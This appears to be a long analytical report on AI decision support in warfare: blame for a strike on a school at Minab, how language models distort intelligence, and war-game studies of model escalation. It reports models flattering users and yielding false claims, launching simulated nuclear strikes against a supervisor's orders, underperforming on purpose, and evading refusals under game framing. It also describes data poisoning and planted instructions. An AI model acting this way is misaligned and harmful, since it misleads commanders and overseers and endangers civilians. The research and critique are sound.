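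Whether this was negligence or recklessness could depend on the reported warnings. If a commander saw an alert that the building might be a school, approving the strike was plainly reckless. But the alerts apparently indicated only that a record was old, and many records had them. Suppose that one old record in 200 now describes a civilian site. An officer who approves one old target has a 0.5% chance of hitting a civilian site, while an officer who approves 1,000 should expect to hit five. He could truthfully say that each target was probably military, but if he had done the calculation, he would have known that striking the whole list would kill civilians.

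### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, and passes that control to the operator along with the instructions. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can do things neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

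Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths, which is the least that soldiers owe even to their enemies. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers can say they warned the army that it might act unpredictably, and the commander can say he did not choose the target. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

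Neither argument, as it stands, fits Minab, because people put the school on the target list and approved it, and no published account describes a learning program doing something unforeseeable. Critics of decision support need a version in which control is divided so widely that everyone involved has an excuse.

Many of the people involved in the Minab strike have an excuse. The analyst wrote down the change in 2019, but the staff who maintained the database never saw the note. Central Command's officers drew up coordinates from the file they were given, and the sailors who launched the missile had only the coordinates. The engineers had built in a warning. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and armies had it long before they had computers. Decision support can make it worse by adding engineers and contractors to the chain, and by giving every officer in it the further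 excuse of having trusted the system.

One reply is that commanders stay liable. An officer who approves an attack cannot delegate the duty of verifying the target to a database. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders of the Minab strike had a warning and the power to wait, so they can't plead, as Sparrow's commander can, that they could not predict what the weapon would do. The doctrine of command responsibility also makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This doctrine is less useful here, because an analyst who believes an old file has committed no crime for which the commander could be liable.

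Punishing only the officer who gave the approval could also be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in that position to a car's crumple zone, because they absorb the blame for a system that others designed. If superiors demanded 1,000 targets in a day and supplied too few analysts, they share the fault. But blaming one person does not excuse another. An officer can be guilty of ignoring a warning even if his superiors are also guilty of making it hard to heed.

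States also answer for their armed forces. If an attack breaks the law of war, the state owes reparation even if nobody identifies a guilty officer. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid China $28 million for the embassy and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Four months after Minab, the Trump administration had not directly accepted the blame, and Iran has no easy way to make the United States pay. Sparrow might object that paying with taxpayers' money doesn't amount to anyone taking responsibility for a death, but a state that pays does at least acknowledge that the dead were wronged.

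An institution can be negligent even if each of its members did a passable job. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the targeting database. The replacement fell years behind schedule, and analysts' notes stayed in tools that the database could not read. Any one of the people involved might fairly say that fixing this was not their job, but the Pentagon can't. It had known about the problem for years when it used the same records to plan a war with thousands of targets, and when its leaders cut the staff who protect civilians.

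Blaming the institution seems the best answer to the responsibility gap at Minab, provided it does not excuse everyone. Nobody can imprison a department, and an officer who clicked past a warning could avoid blame by saying "the system failed". Institutional blame works only if somebody with authority over the institution has to explain what happened, compensate the families and repair the process.

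On the evidence so far, several people and at least one institution could fairly be held responsible for the strike on the school. The Pentagon has the information needed to divide the blame among them but has not released it. The secrecy also poses a more immediate danger. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

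## Language models inside military software and how they fail

The record of the school at Minab was wrong before any language model could have processed it. But language models can introduce errors into accurate reports, and armies now use them for the paperwork before a strike. Officials say Maven can summarise intelligence and draft courses of action. Wood and colleagues add that vendors advertise language models for writing briefings and explaining a changing battlefield in plain prose.

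A language model writes one token at a time. It uses patterns learned from its training data to estimate how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one of the likelier ones. This procedure does not check whether the finished sentence is true. Likely sentences are often true, so readers come to trust the output and miss the false ones.

### One report about a warehouse

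Suppose an army is investigating a warehouse that could hold rockets or flour, as in the earlier example. A patrol reports that, according to a shopkeeper, two lorries came to the warehouse on Tuesday night and may have unloaded rockets. The shopkeeper did not see the cargo and was repeating what his cousin had told him.

In this invented example, a language model summarises the report, merges the summary with forty others, infers what the warehouse is for, answers an analyst's questions and drafts a target file for the commander. Researchers have measured how often models fail at similar tasks.

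### Losing the "may"

A summary has to be short, and the easiest words to cut are the ones that express doubt. Changing "may have unloaded rockets" to "unloaded rockets" and leaving out the cousin also makes the sentence read better.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five light or older models, including GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3, to reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When the models paraphrased radiology findings, between 24 and 38 per cent of the sentences became either more or less certain than the original. Across the tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to add certainty as to remove it. Some used phrases from science journalism that present a tentative finding as a discovery.

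The effect can build up over repeated rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 per cent of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. An intelligence report may be rewritten several times on its way to a commander, and each reader sees only the latest version. The percentages are approximate, because another model judged the certainty of each sentence and human judges often disagreed with one another about the same pairs of sentences.

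Summaries may be especially likely to drop doubt expressed in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became slightly more common. Much intelligence starts as speech, and an unsure informant is more likely to say "I think, maybe" than "this remains unconfirmed".

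Newer models can err in the other direction. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes rewritten research paragraphs in which GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and other models had added qualifications with no basis in the source. If every line of a summary contains a "possibly", the analyst can't tell which one came from the shopkeeper.

### Filling the gaps between reports

In the second step, the model merges the reports. One mentions two lorries, another a rocket launch at 22:15, and a third a man called Karim who owns a haulage firm. The merged text states that Karim's lorries supplied the launch, which none of the reports claims. The model hallucinates this link because text that connects such facts is more common in its training data than text that lists them separately.

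*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models, including versions of GLM, Qwen and Llama, with questions about things that do not exist. The right response was to say that the documents contained no answer. With 32,000 tokens of documents (very roughly 24,000 words), 17 of the 35 models invented answers to more than a quarter of these questions, even at their best settings. The best model, GLM 4.5, did so 1.2 per cent of the time. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested did so at least 10 per cent of the time. Newer models have overtaken most of these, but the effect of length matters for an army that wants to give a model all its documents.

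A merged report can also mislead without inventing anything. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had two DeepSeek V4 models write situation reports on five disasters from social media posts, and compared them with reports by professional aid organisations. The best set of machine reports on one cyclone scored roughly the same as the human ones for covering the expected topics. But across the three main disasters, machine reports contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. They also stated less often who had issued the information and when.

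The models were mostly faithful to the posts, since 85 to 90 per cent of the figures they gave also appeared there, but the posts lacked most of the official figures. An officer who sees a tidy paragraph under every topic heading gets no hint that these figures are missing. In the warehouse case, the merged report could have a full section on "civilian presence" that draws on two posts and omits a census.

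### Flour at night

The third step is to infer what the warehouse is for. In the model's training data, lorries that unload at night near a front line usually carry weapons. But in this city, bakers move flour at night because drones attack lorries by day. A resident would know this, but the model has seen few examples of bakeries in besieged cities, so it infers that the warehouse holds weapons.

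Supplying the right document doesn't always prevent this. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites research in which models judging whether a statement followed from a text seemed to rely partly on whether the statement was familiar from training. A model could therefore give less weight to a report that explains the bakers' habits than to thousands of older reports about ammunition from its training.

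The available figures are an imperfect guide to wartime conditions. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which models invented answers about non-existent things up to 94 per cent of the time. That is the worst result and comes from older models, but a militia formed last week would be missing from the training data just as an invented one would. A more recent example is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

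### What the analyst hopes to hear

Language models tend to produce answers that agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An analyst who types that she is fairly sure a site is a rocket store, and asks whether the evidence supports her, is more likely to get a yes than if she had asked a neutral question, which might have produced "unclear". Part of the cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

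Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, put 240 moral cases to eleven models and asked each question a second time, either with or without a line in which the user stated the opposite opinion. When the user sounded fairly confident, the line had no effect on Opus 5's verdicts. Sonnet 5 switched its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often with the line than without it, and GPT-5 mini 38.1 points more often. On the ten cases where Sonnet 5 had been close to undecided, the increase was 91.7 points. These were moral judgements with no agreed right answer, so the figures do not measure how often a model would abandon a fact. But analysts mostly need help with buildings they are unsure about, and the user's opinion had the most influence in doubtful cases.

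Models also abandon facts if the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had one model play a stubborn user with a false belief and argue with another model for up to 25 turns. Within five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the false claim in 25 per cent of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 42 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51 per cent. Within 25 turns, the rates for the four commercial models ranged from 65 to 97 per cent. These figures include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in.

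A team that works on the same file all night in one long conversation could put a lot of pressure on the software without meaning to, even though few analysts would argue with it for 25 turns.

If the analyst asks her question again an hour later, she may get a different answer. The model picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, grouped into sets of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their scores fell to between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent when they had to get a whole set right consistently over repeated attempts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the best scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra, which still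 failed about one set in thirteen.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures. But 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved images, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and analysts often ask similar questions about lorries.

Engineers can reduce the variation in a model's summaries by making it always pick the most likely token. Belem and colleagues found that with this setting, models more often changed how certain a text sounded, mostly by making it sound more certain. An army that chose this setting to make summaries repeatable could get the same overconfident summary each time.

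### Guesses in a confident tone

The last step is the target file, which has a field for confidence where the model enters "high". For such labels to mean anything, about nine in ten of the files marked "90 per cent" would have to be right. But the model generates a phrase that fits the field without checking how earlier files turned out.

Models learn to guess partly because many tests give a point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) measures how often models guess when they lack the correct answer to a factual question. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59 per cent of such cases and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 55 per cent. Astra guessed this often even though it ranked second of all models for factual knowledge.

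The 59 per cent is Astra's share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it gives wrong answers to 59 per cent of the other 30 and declines to answer the rest, it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 times. About one in five of its 88 answers is then wrong, and the wrong answers look just like the correct ones.

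The words models use to express doubt are also unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to give decisive answers rather than express uncertainty. In a 2023 experiment it cites, models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of the quality of their explanations. That figure is too old to describe current models, but it is a good reason to ignore a displayed confidence score until someone has checked it against results.

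### Text written by the enemy

Everything so far has gone wrong by accident. An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose, in two main ways.

An enemy can make a language model fail by corrupting its training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the internet, and an army may train a model further on its own reports. An enemy can spread false material where developers are likely to gather it. If a false claim about a building or a unit appears often enough, the model becomes likely to repeat it. A subtler attack links a wrong conclusion to a rare phrase. The model behaves normally in tests because testers have no reason to use the phrase, but it gives the wrong conclusion when the enemy uses it.

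An adversary can also plant text in documents that the model will process later. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. A sentence in a social media post or a captured file can therefore act as an instruction, for example to leave a certain site out of the summary. A person reading the originals would find such a sentence odd, but the model is used because nobody has time to read them.

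The enemy might want to hide a real rocket store, or to have the army bomb a clinic because the pictures would damage the army's standing abroad. In the second case, a few plausible posts about rockets may be enough without any planted instruction, especially if the merged report leaves out who wrote them.

Companies can tell a chatbot to ignore untrusted websites, but an intelligence service can't avoid untrusted text, because intercepted messages and captured papers come from the enemy. The service can mark such material as hostile, keep its source attached at every step and limit what the model may do after processing it. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, because the model still has to process the text to summarise it.

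### Five good steps and one shared mistake

If the model got each of the five steps right for 98 per cent of files, and errors at one step were unrelated to errors at the others, about 90 per cent of files (0.98 to the fifth power) would have no errors. Out of 1,000 target files, about 96 would contain at least one mistake. If each step were 95 per cent reliable, about 226 would. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, like a wrong time for a lorry, but the commander can't tell which ones are.

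If one model does all five steps, its errors are probably related. A dialect word that the model misreads in the summary will probably cause trouble again in the merge. This overlap makes the total look better, because if the same 2 per cent of files went wrong at every step, 98 per cent of files would be free of error instead of 90 per cent.

If the army uses a second model to check the first model's files, it may miss many errors when both models have the same weaknesses. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 files contain an error. If the second model misses 2 per cent of errors, and its misses are unrelated to the first model's weaknesses, four bad files get through. If it is a copy of the first model, it could pass all 200.

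When several headquarters use the same language model, they also share its errors. Human analysts' mistakes tend to occur on different days and involve different buildings, and a colleague may notice them. A model that takes the local word for flour sacks to mean ammunition crates could make that mistake about every bakery in the city on the same morning. Two headquarters using it would then reach the same conclusion and seem to confirm each other, much as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. If commanders also asked the model how to respond to an attack, any tendency to recommend escalation would affect the advice they all received at once.

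Until May 2026 the Pentagon had authorised only one supplier of frontier models for its most highly classified networks. It then raised the number to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Having several suppliers helps because a different model is less likely to produce the same false account of Karim's lorries, but some weaknesses are common to the whole industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, and every one gave users more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. An analyst who expects rockets and consults three models may get three answers that favour her view, which is worse than getting one if she counts them as independent.

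### Testing a model that keeps changing

An army could in principle measure all these error rates on its own files before relying on a model. One obstacle is that the model may be replaced before the results are in. Developers release new versions every few months or faster, and the Pentagon now wants them in use within 30 days of release.

A newer version of a model can also be worse at the task a user needs it for. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on a broad index of ability, but 14 points lower on a set of questions about software code because it left key facts out of its answers more often. An office that summarises intelligence would care a lot about such omissions, but would have upgraded if it had relied on the broad index alone.

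Testers need many files to detect a small difference in error rates between two versions. If the old version gets 2 per cent of files wrong and the new one gets 3 per cent, they need about 3,800 files for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per file, checking the new version's output would take 1,900 hours, or a little over 30 ten-hour days for six analysts. A large army could do this for one task in one region, but would struggle to repeat it for every task and every release.

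Testers also need to know the right answers. For a warehouse, they must find out what was inside, and a strike may destroy the evidence. Peacetime exercises supply cleaner data, but the enemy in them behaves as the planners imagined. Perry World House considers it almost impossible for a dataset to capture every aspect of a battlefield, and notes that simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield either.

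The way militaries use software changes, as do the models inside it. Perry World House notes that operators' experiments helped turn Maven from a video tool into a targeting tool. Testing how well software labels lorries provides little evidence of how well it chooses which lorries to bomb.

Even a careful test can be run under the wrong conditions. In the *SPINE* experiment, the failure rate for GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 25 per cent after five turns of conversation to 65 per cent after 25, so a test that stopped at five turns would have missed the increase. Huang and Zhang's results suggest a similar problem, because an average over mostly easy cases hides how much a model's behaviour shifts on the hard ones.

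Models might also behave differently because they are being tested. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, though by January it had seen no evidence that they did so spontaneously. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the same institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

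### Falling error rates and tired staff

Defenders of language models can reply that critics rely on outdated failures. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, gives GPT-5.5 a guessing rate of 86 per cent on the Artificial Analysis test. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in November was 59 per cent. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a far lower figure for a Google model on the November version of the test. The test changed between June and November, which may account for part of the improvement. But if Gemini's figure is comparable, a model can answer many questions correctly and still decline nearly all those it would get wrong.

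Progress on other failures is less clear. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invented the names of software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download. The best of five models in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 3.63 per cent of mentions, compared with 3.59 per cent for the best model of 2024. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no significant trend in sycophancy over time. An army therefore can't assume that the next release will fix a particular problem.

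Better software around the model may help more than a better model. With retrieval, a program first finds the relevant documents and gives them to the model, so the model relies less on memory. This doesn't stop hallucination, since the models that invented answers about documents had been given those documents. Instructions to preserve the original certainty also help a little. Belem and colleagues found that such instructions reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them.

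Cross-checks are more promising. A simple program can search the original reports for every name, time and number in the target file. Kumar used this kind of check to match numbers in machine-written reports to the posts behind them, and 24 of the 25 matches he examined by hand were genuine. Such a program could confirm the time of the launch and Karim's name, but it would not detect that the file falsely links them or omits the word "may".

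The strongest reply is that people make the same errors. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that human writers make about 30 per cent of scientific findings sound more certain when reporting them in the media. A tired analyst can drop caveats, confuse two men with the same name and tell a colonel what he wants to hear. She may also skip 30 of the 40 reports. No language model was involved when people kept a school on a target list for years. If a model makes fewer serious errors than the staff an army actually has, refusing to use it could lead to more civilian deaths.

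It is unknown whether models make fewer mistakes than military staff, because no public test has compared the two on the same files. In civilian office work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. That result doesn't settle the question, because those employees were presumably better rested than military targeting staff several weeks into a war.

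A fair test would give the same set of old reports to a tired team, a model, and a team with a model, then count the serious errors in the files each produces. It should also record whether the errors are the same, because ten analysts who each make a different mistake can correct one another. Colleagues can also ask an analyst where a claim came from. If a file mentions rockets, the analyst may explain that the shopkeeper's report said only that a cousin thought there might be some. Software can offer something close to this if every claim in the target file links to the sentence it came from and someone has time to check the links.

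## Simulated crises: language models advising on escalation and nuclear use

A language model can get every fact right and still give dangerous advice. If an officer asks how to respond to a blockade and the model favors force, the options presented to the leader may be harsher than those a human staff would have drawn up. Researchers test for this bias by putting models into simulated crises and counting the actions they choose. They have no real cases for comparison, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

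The worry that computers could escalate conflicts predates language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) cites research on early American attempts to replace human players in war games with computer models, in which play became more "rational" and nuclear use more common.

### Eight invented countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. In each game, a single model played all eight leaders, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and each model played each scenario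 ten times.

Each action was worth points, from minus 2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. A country's escalation score was the sum of its points. It would take 30 peaceful steps to cancel out one nuclear attack, so a single launch in a quiet game can raise the average a lot.

All five models escalated early, even when the game began without a conflict. The countries they played built up arms against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and hard to predict. GPT-4-Base escalated most, which suggests that training on human feedback restrains models somewhat. All five models are now obsolete, but later researchers reused the game's design.

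Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt the game that starts without a conflict, using a small model called Mistral 7B, and tested two simple ways to reduce escalation. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to near zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. They also tried changing a few dozen words of the instructions. When the instructions asked the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, the score fell by 57 per cent and there were no nuclear attacks, compared with about six across the ten unmodified games.

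Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, but their evidence is limited to one small model and ten games per setting, and some escalation remained under every treatment. A commander who wants bolder advice can also reverse the remedy by writing a few dozen different words. In tests by Belem and colleagues, lowering the temperature made summaries sound more certain than their sources.

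### Experts in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same simulated crisis to language models and to 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The experts advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then recommended a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

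GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. But some disagreements were serious. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, although both models also had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon.

The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A model that simulates a staff may therefore leave out the objections that someone on a good staff would raise.

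### Civilian targets

Escalation scores measure how violent a model's choices are, but not who they hurt. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated conflicts in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the rule of distinction forbids. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such attacks per game, and Gemini chose 0.90.

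Drinkall also gave the strikes a simulated civilian casualty value. The mean rose by about two thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns of the games to 27.7 in the late ones, without anyone deciding to raise it. In Gaza, by contrast, commanders set the number of civilian deaths they would accept, according to the soldiers' testimony.

Newer models were not automatically safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including some built for step-by-step reasoning. Models in the study launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. This result matters most for systems that can act on their own, since a system that only advises cannot launch a strike.

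### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most widely discussed games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

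On every turn, each side picked one of 30 steps on an "escalation ladder", an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each step a number that the models could not see. The numbers rank the steps but do not measure harm. Complete surrender is −95, a return to the starting line is 0, and all-out conventional war is 100. A tactical nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850, and carrying out that threat is 1,000.

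In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions. Claude threatened cities in 64 per cent of its games but never attacked them. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most with the situation. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six.

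The 95 per cent figure includes threats against cities, because these rank higher on the escalation ladder than a tactical strike. It is also a share of games, not of the 658 separate choices the two sides made. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also ended every game at that level, such choices would make up only about a tenth of the total. Counting by game is still reasonable, since a single nuclear strike would be disastrous.

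### One turn of one game

In a game called Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were each told that the other side was trying to overthrow its government. By turn 19 of a maximum of 20, GPT-5.2 was losing territory.

Both models began by assessing the situation. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 often threatened more severe action than it took. On turn 18, for example, GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat (350) but then carried out a conventional assault (80).

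Each model then predicted the other's move. Gemini expected all-out conventional war (100), while GPT-5.2 expected a nuclear attack.

Next, each model chose a public announcement and an actual move, and the two could differ. GPT-5.2 announced and ordered a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Players see each other's announcements only after the turn, so the announcement gave Gemini no warning.

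Finally, the program worked out the result. Any nuclear-level move has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raises it by one to three steps. An accident raised GPT-5.2's move three steps, past 850 and 950 to 1,000, so the limited strikes became an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and the game ended. Gemini's forecast was 625 points below GPT-5.2's chosen move and 900 below the result.

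Some of Payne's footnotes list the 1,000 as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text attributes it to the accident. The reasons GPT-5.2 gave fit the lower number. The difference matters for the published totals, which show all-out nuclear war in 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's games and 7 per cent of Gemini's. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, while Gemini's only case was deliberate.

Even so, GPT-5.2 deliberately chose several nuclear strikes. A president who received its reasoning as advice would have seen the strikes described as a "controlled but decisive" move.

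### Asking for a recommendation

In decision support, a model normally answers an officer's question rather than running a country. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this use more directly. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. They changed the country and added sentences to turn these scenarios into 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

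In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the share was 42 per cent. Whether a leader saw a nuclear recommendation could therefore depend on which run the staff passed on. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

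In otherwise identical scenarios, nuclear options made up an average of 31 per cent of the models' advice to North Korea and 10 per cent of their advice to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries' real doctrines threaten early nuclear use. Adding both a statement that the state's survival was at risk and a mention of a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

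*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language used can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear power on the last move of a contest with a country that could not retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power was already winning easily, so a strike served no purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 12 of 30 runs in English, but in none of the 30 in Japanese.

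The language a model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37 per cent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included the moral consequences and the lives at stake, neither of which was in the prompt. An American and a Japanese officer at the same headquarters could therefore ask one model the same question and get opposite advice. Five of the nine models, however, launched in most runs whatever the language.

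### From a game to a war

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and its results vary enormously.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 450 or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with deadline | Lead a state that must be ahead at the end | 450 or higher in 8 of 8 games |
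| Touchent | Advise on the last move against a defenceless rival | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

The measures differ, but most of the variation in results probably comes from the tasks. Touchent's instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and made launching a certain, risk-free way to win. Payne's rules give territory to whichever side picks the higher step. A model that plays to win under such rules has little reason to make concessions, so the finding that no model made any is weaker than it sounds.

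The wording of Payne's scenarios also encourages escalation. In First Strike Crisis, players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so Gemini was close to following instructions when it chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4.

Nuclear use in Payne's mineral race scenario is harder to explain away, because losing would mean economic and technological decline, not destruction. Two states compete for mining rights, and whoever holds more territory after turn 15 gets them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a tactical nuclear weapon to win, when a sensible adviser would have told the leader to give up the minerals.

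Models may also behave differently because they treat the crisis as fiction. Touchent reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the question was presented as a move in a board game. This suggests that games can overstate how willing a model would be to give a recommendation in a real emergency. But armies also plan through exercises and hypothetical cases, so an officer could bypass the refusal unintentionally.

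Rivera and colleagues tried to keep models from treating the scenario as a simulation by not mentioning one and telling them that their actions would have real-world consequences. Naming the countries after colours may still have revealed that the scenario was fictional. Jensen and colleagues used real states in their scenarios, and nuclear threats still appeared regularly, so a fictional setting cannot be the whole explanation.

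Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargaming, raise a different objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a war between human governments, but the results still matter when deciding whether a government should consult a model, because that decision depends on how the model behaves.

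Their explanation for the escalation is also plausible. Models learn about nuclear strategy from books that dwell on threats and resolve, and from official statements. These statements exaggerate a state's willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on others believing the state would use them. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. If this is right, a model could recommend threats that the officials who wrote the doctrine would never carry out.

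Human players escalate too. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options from four exercises for graduate students, three of them about international crises. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The natural comparison would be how often two human teams agree, but this is unknown because the number of decisions suggests that each role had only one student team.

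The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares a human and an AI version of the US National Security Council in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively. This was a single exercise, and games may make people bolder than they would be in office. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security website, warns that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that reality does not.

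Newer study designs address several of the older criticisms. Payne set different models against each other over many turns. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, repeated every question and had other experts review the scenarios. They also reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, but the alternatives they proposed were usually close to one of the listed options.

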